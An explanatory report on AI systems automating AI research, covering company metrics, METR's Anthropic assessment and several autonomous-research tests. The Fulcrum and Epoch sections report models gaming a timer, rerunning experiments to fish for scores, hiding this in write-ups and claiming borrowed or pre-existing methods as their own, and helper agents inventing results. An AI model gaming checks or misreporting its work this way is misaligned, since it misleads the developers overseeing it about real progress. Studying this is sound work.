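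In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

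### Sol and Luna

The clearest example of one model training another comes from GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. Sol is the most capable, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna after Luna had finished pretraining.

Through Codex, a researcher gave Sol what OpenAI called a "fairly under-specified prompt" to find the right training settings, pick suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said at the launch that a team of senior researchers might once have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

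Her colleague Jason Liu later explained that Sol had adapted mostly existing settings to a smaller model and run the training job. OpenAI had already used those settings to post-train Sol itself. Liu estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but he still called it "a huge deal".

OpenAI never meant Luna to be more capable than Sol, so Luna was not a successor. This made Sol's task much easier, because Sol started from settings that had already produced a stronger model, and OpenAI could compare Luna with Sol to see whether the training had worked. People training a successor have to find out which changes will produce abilities that no existing model has, and they may lack tests hard enough to detect those abilities.

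Most of the five roles also stayed with people. OpenAI's staff decided to make Luna, supplied the chips and developed the original recipe. Sol ran the training and did a small part of the research. It checked that the job was running properly, which is much easier than checking that the finished model is good enough to release.

The episode is still relevant to successors because the post-training of a new flagship model can also begin with the previous recipe, which someone has to adapt and run. If AI can do that, it might save about four weeks of skilled labour on each model. But settings that work for a smaller model may fail on a larger one with unfamiliar abilities, and then someone has to work out why. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the three models could not yet reliably design and carry out full post-training recipes for a range of base models. OpenAI also judged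 that none of them had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude decides what to try next in research, such as when investigating a failed training run. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and picked 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

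Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, or in about 17 more of the 129 moments. Anthropic uses the test to compare models with one another. It says the test is not a fair contest between people and models, because it chose moments when the researcher had done badly.

Anthropic checked the judge for bias by repeating the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice. In these cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. As a rough estimate, if researchers choose badly a tenth of the time, a model that wins 64% of those cases and 20% of the others would beat them about 24% of the time overall. It would win more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of cases.

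A model with these scores could still be a useful adviser, since it often has a better idea than the researcher at moments when the researcher is about to waste time. But researchers can't recognize those moments as they happen, and Anthropic could identify them only because it knew how each session ended. To direct research on its own, a model would also have to do well at all the other moments.

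### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's most recent measure covers all its AI research and development, not just code. According to the company's September figures, Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

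The share of work that Claude leads (26%) can be much lower than the share of code it writes (80%). When an engineer designs a change and has Claude write it, the code counts toward the 80%, but the work doesn't necessarily count toward the 26%.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. The copies could both overrate or both underrate Claude's part in the work. Written records may also miss some human contributions, such as a researcher's decision to drop a bad idea before mentioning it to anyone.

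The rise from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts only once people do little beyond supervising it. If Claude fell just short of that threshold on many tasks in February and just passed it in August, the index would jump even though the work had changed only modestly. Even so, a 26-fold rise in six months is hard to explain without a substantial change in how the company works.

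Automated systems also do most of the routine checking of Anthropic's agents. One system examines actions before the agents take them. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to people.

### From lines of code to research output

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, plan experiments and interpret results. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the increase implied for researcher uplift, which is how many times faster a researcher works with AI than without it. His simplest model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, with each weighted by the share of time it took before AI:

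researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has not helped with anything else, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The result depends a lot on this choice, since the same formula gives 1.9 for 30% and 4.3 for 70%.

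The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and a researcher's other work. Kwa found that other values barely change the answer if researchers divide their time sensibly. The table shows what each value would imply about the researchers who produced eight times as much code.

| σ between coding and other work | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
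|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make coding about 23 times faster, which would also free a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, extra code is more useful, so researchers spend most of their time on it and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

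At σ = 0, code output could at most have doubled, because researchers would have moved their time to their other work and could at most have doubled that work. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck in the rest of the researcher's job, as long as the extra code is worth writing. It is not evidence about compute bottlenecks, which make a company's overall progress speed up by less than its researchers do.

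But the extra code may well be worth less than the old code, because AI may help much more with unimportant programs than with important ones. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In a METR experiment with early-2025 models, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With the middle estimate of 1.83, an eightfold increase in lines is only a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, and the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The newer models don't seem to be much wordier than earlier ones.

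Some of the code may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. People may also code more than they should because AI has made it fun. If half of the 4.4-fold increase had no research value, the useful increase would be 2.2-fold, and the uplift would be only about 1.5.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the true figure is probably above 2. He stresses that this is his opinion and that others at METR disagree. The estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

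### What staff report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition should exclude most barely useful code, but Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

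Kwa's formula reaches four only if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work between two and three times as productive, depending on whether the first or second quarter's code figures better match what people experienced in March. This is possible, since Claude can also run experiments and analyse results, but it would be surprising if AI had helped that much with deciding what to work on.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they had little experience with the tools, but the gap shows that sincere estimates can be very wrong.

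METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. It collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each one. Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both results were compatible with a small slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most.

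Staff surveys can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied heavily on a separate survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

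The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. Participants read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but not those who gave the lowest answer. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests.

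Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose, among other measures, recording how researchers spend their time. These records would be more useful than another poll, because they would replace Kwa's guess that coding used to take half the working day and show whether researchers now spend more or less time on it. Outsiders can't collect them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the public evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even when a company lets evaluators in, it may not let them publish what they find. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

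## Tests of AI systems doing research on their own

Company records describe people and AI working together, so they can't show how much the AI could do alone. To find out, researchers have given AI systems whole research tasks and scored the results. In the simplest tests, people set the goal and a computer measures success. In the most open-ended tests, the AI gets a question that nobody has published an answer to, and experts judge what it writes. AI already beats skilled people at some of the simplest tasks, but it clearly fails at the most open-ended ones.

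### Speeding up a piece of code

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

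This doesn't mean that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times faster, because the figure depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that frontier developers use. The test also runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all start from the same code. Making code 4 times faster requires halving its running time twice, while making it 52 times faster requires almost six halvings, each usually harder than the last. A person with weeks to work on it might also get well beyond 4.

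METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people did a similar task with AI help. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast, matching the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. Because everyone did the same task, participants could not hold back the work where AI helps most, as developers had done in METR's earlier experiment. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

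### A research problem with a score

The Claude agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment on weak-to-strong supervision had more freedom. They proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two people recovered 23%.

The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour. The two people had about a week. If each worked 40 hours, their total was 80 hours, a tenth of the agents'. Some of the agents' lead may therefore come from working more hours, although being able to run many agents at once is a real advantage of AI labour.

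The agents could also measure their score repeatedly, so they may have found methods that suited the test's particular models and data. That would help explain why their success carried over poorly to production scale. Anthropic also notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Those choices gave the agents a number to improve, which researchers often lack when they start on a new problem.

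### Training a small model in fewer steps

In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect reported 153 runs of a harder test, covering 18 models. The test used the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents started with a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed, but without internet access they had to find it themselves. Each run had eight AI chips.

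The table gives the best result for some of the models. The last column is the length of the run that produced it.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

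Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of output. Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically finished about 54 steps apart after a day, which is 8% of the gap. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the results show what a model can do on a good attempt.

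No run produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, all close to published ones, but differed in how well they experimented. Training results vary by chance, so one bad run is weak evidence against an idea. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 even tested pairs of changes that had each made results worse on their own, and found that some pairs improved them.

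The best agents also questioned what they had been told. Prime Intellect's instructions slightly overstated how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were more common near the top of the ranking. The agents developed these habits without being told to, which suggests a modest form of research taste and is encouraging for automating research.

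Prime Intellect is not sure that methods from the contest would work at larger scale, so it is unclear how much they would help with a frontier model. Prime Intellect also cites a related test by the company Intology, in which agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The lower result could be due to different models, less time or a different version of the contest.

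### Beating the clock by cheating

Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, but one whose scoring left loopholes. The task was to train a network on one chip, as quickly as possible, to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. The best existing method took 1.98 seconds. Fulcrum gave three models five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt.

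Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the existing method. Fable 5 reduced the time to 1.83 seconds, a gain of 7.6%, mainly by training on shrunken pictures first and full-sized ones later. People had already used this trick in other image contests, but not in this one. Opus 4.8 had also come up with the trick but never tested it, because it wrongly concluded that an existing entry already used it.

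The automatic timer had recorded a 22% gain for Fable 5, but much of it disappeared when Fulcrum removed the changes that shortened the measured time without improving the training. Fable 5 had prepared data before the clock started and added a 60-second pause before each timed run to let the chip cool. In some attempts, it also resubmitted the same code many times to try to get a faster machine.

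Fable 5 used the word "genuine" only for its real improvements, which suggests it could tell them apart from the tricks. In several attempts, it began cheating after it had declared the work finished and received an automated message to keep improving. In one final report, it also took credit for parts of the method it had started with. A developer relying on the timer and the report would have overestimated the progress by a factor of three.

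### Inventing a training method

In the speedruns, any improvement counts, including one borrowed from the literature. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), by two members of the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI can come up with something new. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours to develop a post-training method better than a strong existing one. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

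On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best score. This raises the reported score even when the method is useless. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the method's true level. The models' reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as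 largely new in their write-ups.

Newer models did better, but probably because they already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partially reconstructing SDPO, though it did not acknowledge doing so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the SDPO paper. The models therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

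The test compares the models with only one human-developed method, SDPO, which Epoch AI chose from methods that had succeeded. Many human projects fail, and nobody knows how often a good team with 3,000 chip-hours would match SDPO. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models could not reliably replace the team behind a successful paper, but weaker evidence that they do worse than an average team. Fable 5's score might also be too low if the hidden restriction Anthropic placed on AI-development work at the model's launch was still active, though this could not explain Sol's result.

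### Answering an open research question

Some developers test more open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But reviewers at large AI conferences often disagree, and at one such conference a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer that submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it need not report the rejections.

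Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a method that avoids this problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table differ from the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a further budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

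The authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, the lowest possible score. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

Most of the collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one technical fault. This fits the results of CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published studies from their code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems' success rate on the test rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later.

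The agents' early hypotheses were also good, and resembled the authors' own first ideas. But the agents tested them on small or handmade datasets, got weak results and dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with about 60% of their model budget unspent, even though they had failed to meet their own standard for a good paper.

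Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended acceptance. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which describes another test of autonomous research, warns against relying on that tool alone and concludes that compute was not the bottleneck.

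Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the result. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had been instructed to check the helpers' work, caught every case.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults they described were basic, such as treating a few failed attempts as proof that nothing could work. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw almost all the same failures. The study is still worth repeating with newer models, since Opus 4.8 did far worse than Fable 5 in the nanoGPT contest.

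Another test from November 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less is known about it. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models had 12 hours and access to AI chips to work on 25 machine-learning problems, and had to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target.

### METR's wider set of tasks

METR has tried to cover everything from short coding tasks to research judgement in one set of tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

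The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is very important for building successors, because a developer can't tell whether a new model is better without tests that the old one fails.

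*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the measure behind Tadepalli's capability estimate by varying the assumptions about how long people take on each task. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than a specific figure for one model, such as 16 hours.

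Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude's horizon passed through this range as it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half in early 2025, so some of that rise may have taken less improvement than it seemed to.

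Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and research planning. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). An average over such different tasks is a poor measure of research planning in particular, but it suggests that these models can do a good part of a research organisation's routine work.

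### Why one model can succeed and fail

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap in the nanoGPT contest but achieved none of SDPO's gain. A shortage of chips does not explain the difference, because its best nanoGPT run used about 1,700 chip-hours and Epoch AI gave it 3,000.

In the nanoGPT contest, Fable 5 could combine ideas that it probably knew from its training data, but to match SDPO, it had to find something it did not know or get unusually good results from older ideas. The contest also let it add up many small gains and use a single number to judge whether each change had helped.

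The difference in honesty seems to depend partly on the scoring. After earlier models exploited weaker rules, Prime Intellect required its agents to repeat a method eight times, with random settings they could not choose, before it counted. An independent AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. Epoch AI's researchers and Fulcrum had to find the cheating themselves and regrade the work, which took some of the human time that automation is supposed to save.

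Strict rules are much harder to write for an open question. An agent can follow every rule and still spend six days on a dull version of the problem, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did. They needed the taste to see that a result was not worth publishing and the willingness to start again. When there is a clear score and experiments need few resources, an agent can partly make up for poor taste by trying more things, but this doesn't help if it can't tell which attempt was best.

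How much this matters depends on what kind of research drives AI progress. Anthropic argues that new ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI systems that do well on tasks with clear scores could speed up progress a lot, even if they never write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. But even incremental work needs someone to decide what to measure, and in the tests where AI did best, people had already made that decision.

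### The roles that nobody has tested

People decided to start each of these projects and supplied the compute. The table shows who filled the other three roles in making a successor.

| Test | Researching | Running the training | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code test | AI, towards a fixed goal | AI, on a small model | Automatic checks |
| METR's pilot | People with AI | People with AI | A measured running time |
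| Weak-to-strong agents | AI | AI, below production scale | A score that people designed |
| Prime Intellect | AI | AI, on a small model | A fixed program |
| Fulcrum | AI | AI, on a small network | A timer, then a human audit |
| Epoch AI's SDPO test | AI | AI, in post-training only | Fixed measures, then human review |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI, on a question from people | AI, in small experiments | AI reviewers, then human experts |
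| METR's test-design task | AI | Not part of the task | METR staff |

None of these tests covers the whole process of building a frontier successor. Fulcrum describes an experiment that would come close, in which many Opus 4.8 agents take over Anthropic's chips and data and try to train a model as good as Mythos. Nobody is likely to run it because it would cost too much. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 chip-hours. For $500 million, one could rent 116,000 chips for 90 days, which would provide about 250 million chip-hours, some 80,000 times as many.

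Even that experiment would be easier than making a true successor, because the agents would know that a model like Mythos was possible and people could compare their model with the real one. Fulcrum still expects that AI would find the experiment difficult to do alone, because no one could write scoring rules without loopholes for such a long and complicated project, and models tend to follow the wording of a task rather than its intent. When an agent cheats in a two-second training run, a person can find the trick and run the code again, but a developer that discovered the same problem after a three-month run would already have paid for it.

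## How much faster AI development has become

If AI labour speeds up research, a company that uses a lot of it should be improving its models faster than before. In 2026 METR had an unusual chance to check this from inside a frontier developer, Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

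### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to its unreleased models.

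The main estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts for chance variation in the scores, but not for uncertainty about the method. Combining tests into a single score requires estimating how hard each test is, and different ways of doing this give different rates of progress. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. All of them are above 1, so it is fairly certain that progress has sped up, but the size of the speed-up could be anywhere from negligible to enormous.

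Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and favour the 1.4 estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so comparing them with competitors' models would understate what Anthropic has achieved, which would favour 1.9.

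METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The 80% estimate applies only to the present, because METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, so the extra speed still comes from people and AI working together. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

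### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and used that right to redact most of METR's most informative evidence. METR lists the kinds of evidence it saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions cover the steps that a sceptical reader most needs explained. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but the supporting evidence is redacted, as are the reasons for the 80% guess. Readers can examine the index and its error bars, but they have to trust METR for the rest. METR itself says that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

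Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it. But publication would have let other specialists debate those interpretations.

METR disclosed other weaknesses in the assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions.

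An earlier episode shows what outside access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same report was less sure. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

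Brinsa complains that in November the public again got a verdict without the evidence needed to check it. That criticism is fair, but it gives no reason to think the verdict is too high. In August, Anthropic's public wording had made it look slower than its private estimate did, even though a company preparing to sell shares might want to look fast.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

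Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of progress means researchers must be working perhaps ten times as fast, not just twice. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her argument has three steps.

Cotra separates two reasons models improve. Developers train them with more compute, and researchers find "compute multipliers", methods that get more out of the same compute. AI researchers speed up only the search for better methods. Suppose a company used to gain four doublings a year, two from extra training compute and two from better methods. To gain eight with the same growth in compute, it needs six from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If methods had supplied four of six doublings, they would need to supply ten of twelve, so they would have to improve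 2.5 times as fast. She gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone produces less than proportional progress. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so research output grows with the square root of labour. To find compute multipliers two to three times as fast by adding only labour, a company needs four to nine times as much of it.

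Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the necessary uplift after several months at about tenfold, though she does not derive that number exactly. If methods must improve 2.5 times as fast, the square-root rule requires 6.25 times as much labour, and getting from there to ten takes another 1.6-fold increase. Under the same rule, that increase would offset ideas having become about 26% harder to find than they would have been at the old pace.

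The most important assumption is how much labour matters relative to experiment compute. The table shows the labour uplift needed, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Weight of labour | Methods improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.50 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 15.6 | 27 |

The weight of 0.55 comes from Ryan Greenblatt, and Kwa (2026) used it to calculate that doubling the pace of research requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5 times. Ho and Whitfill based the weight of one-third on OpenAI's spending. The public part of METR's assessment doesn't show which weight is right for Anthropic.

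All three rows also assume that labour can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, unlimited labour could only double research output, and the larger speed-ups in the table would be impossible. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, about 4.5 times the labour would make methods improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, its finding is evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks.

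### What staff say

Cotra notes that her figure of ten fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say the company's internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. In March, the median answer in a staff poll was four.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought even that lower number very unlikely. According to its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood said that if it believed this, it would expect powerful AI much sooner. Cotra uses the same strict definition. A tenfold uplift in her sense is worth far more than ten people on each job, because people in a team have to wait for each other and explain things.

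The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the table would have fitted any staff-reported figure from about 4 to 27, depending on the weight given to labour. People have also badly misjudged in the past how much AI speeds them up.

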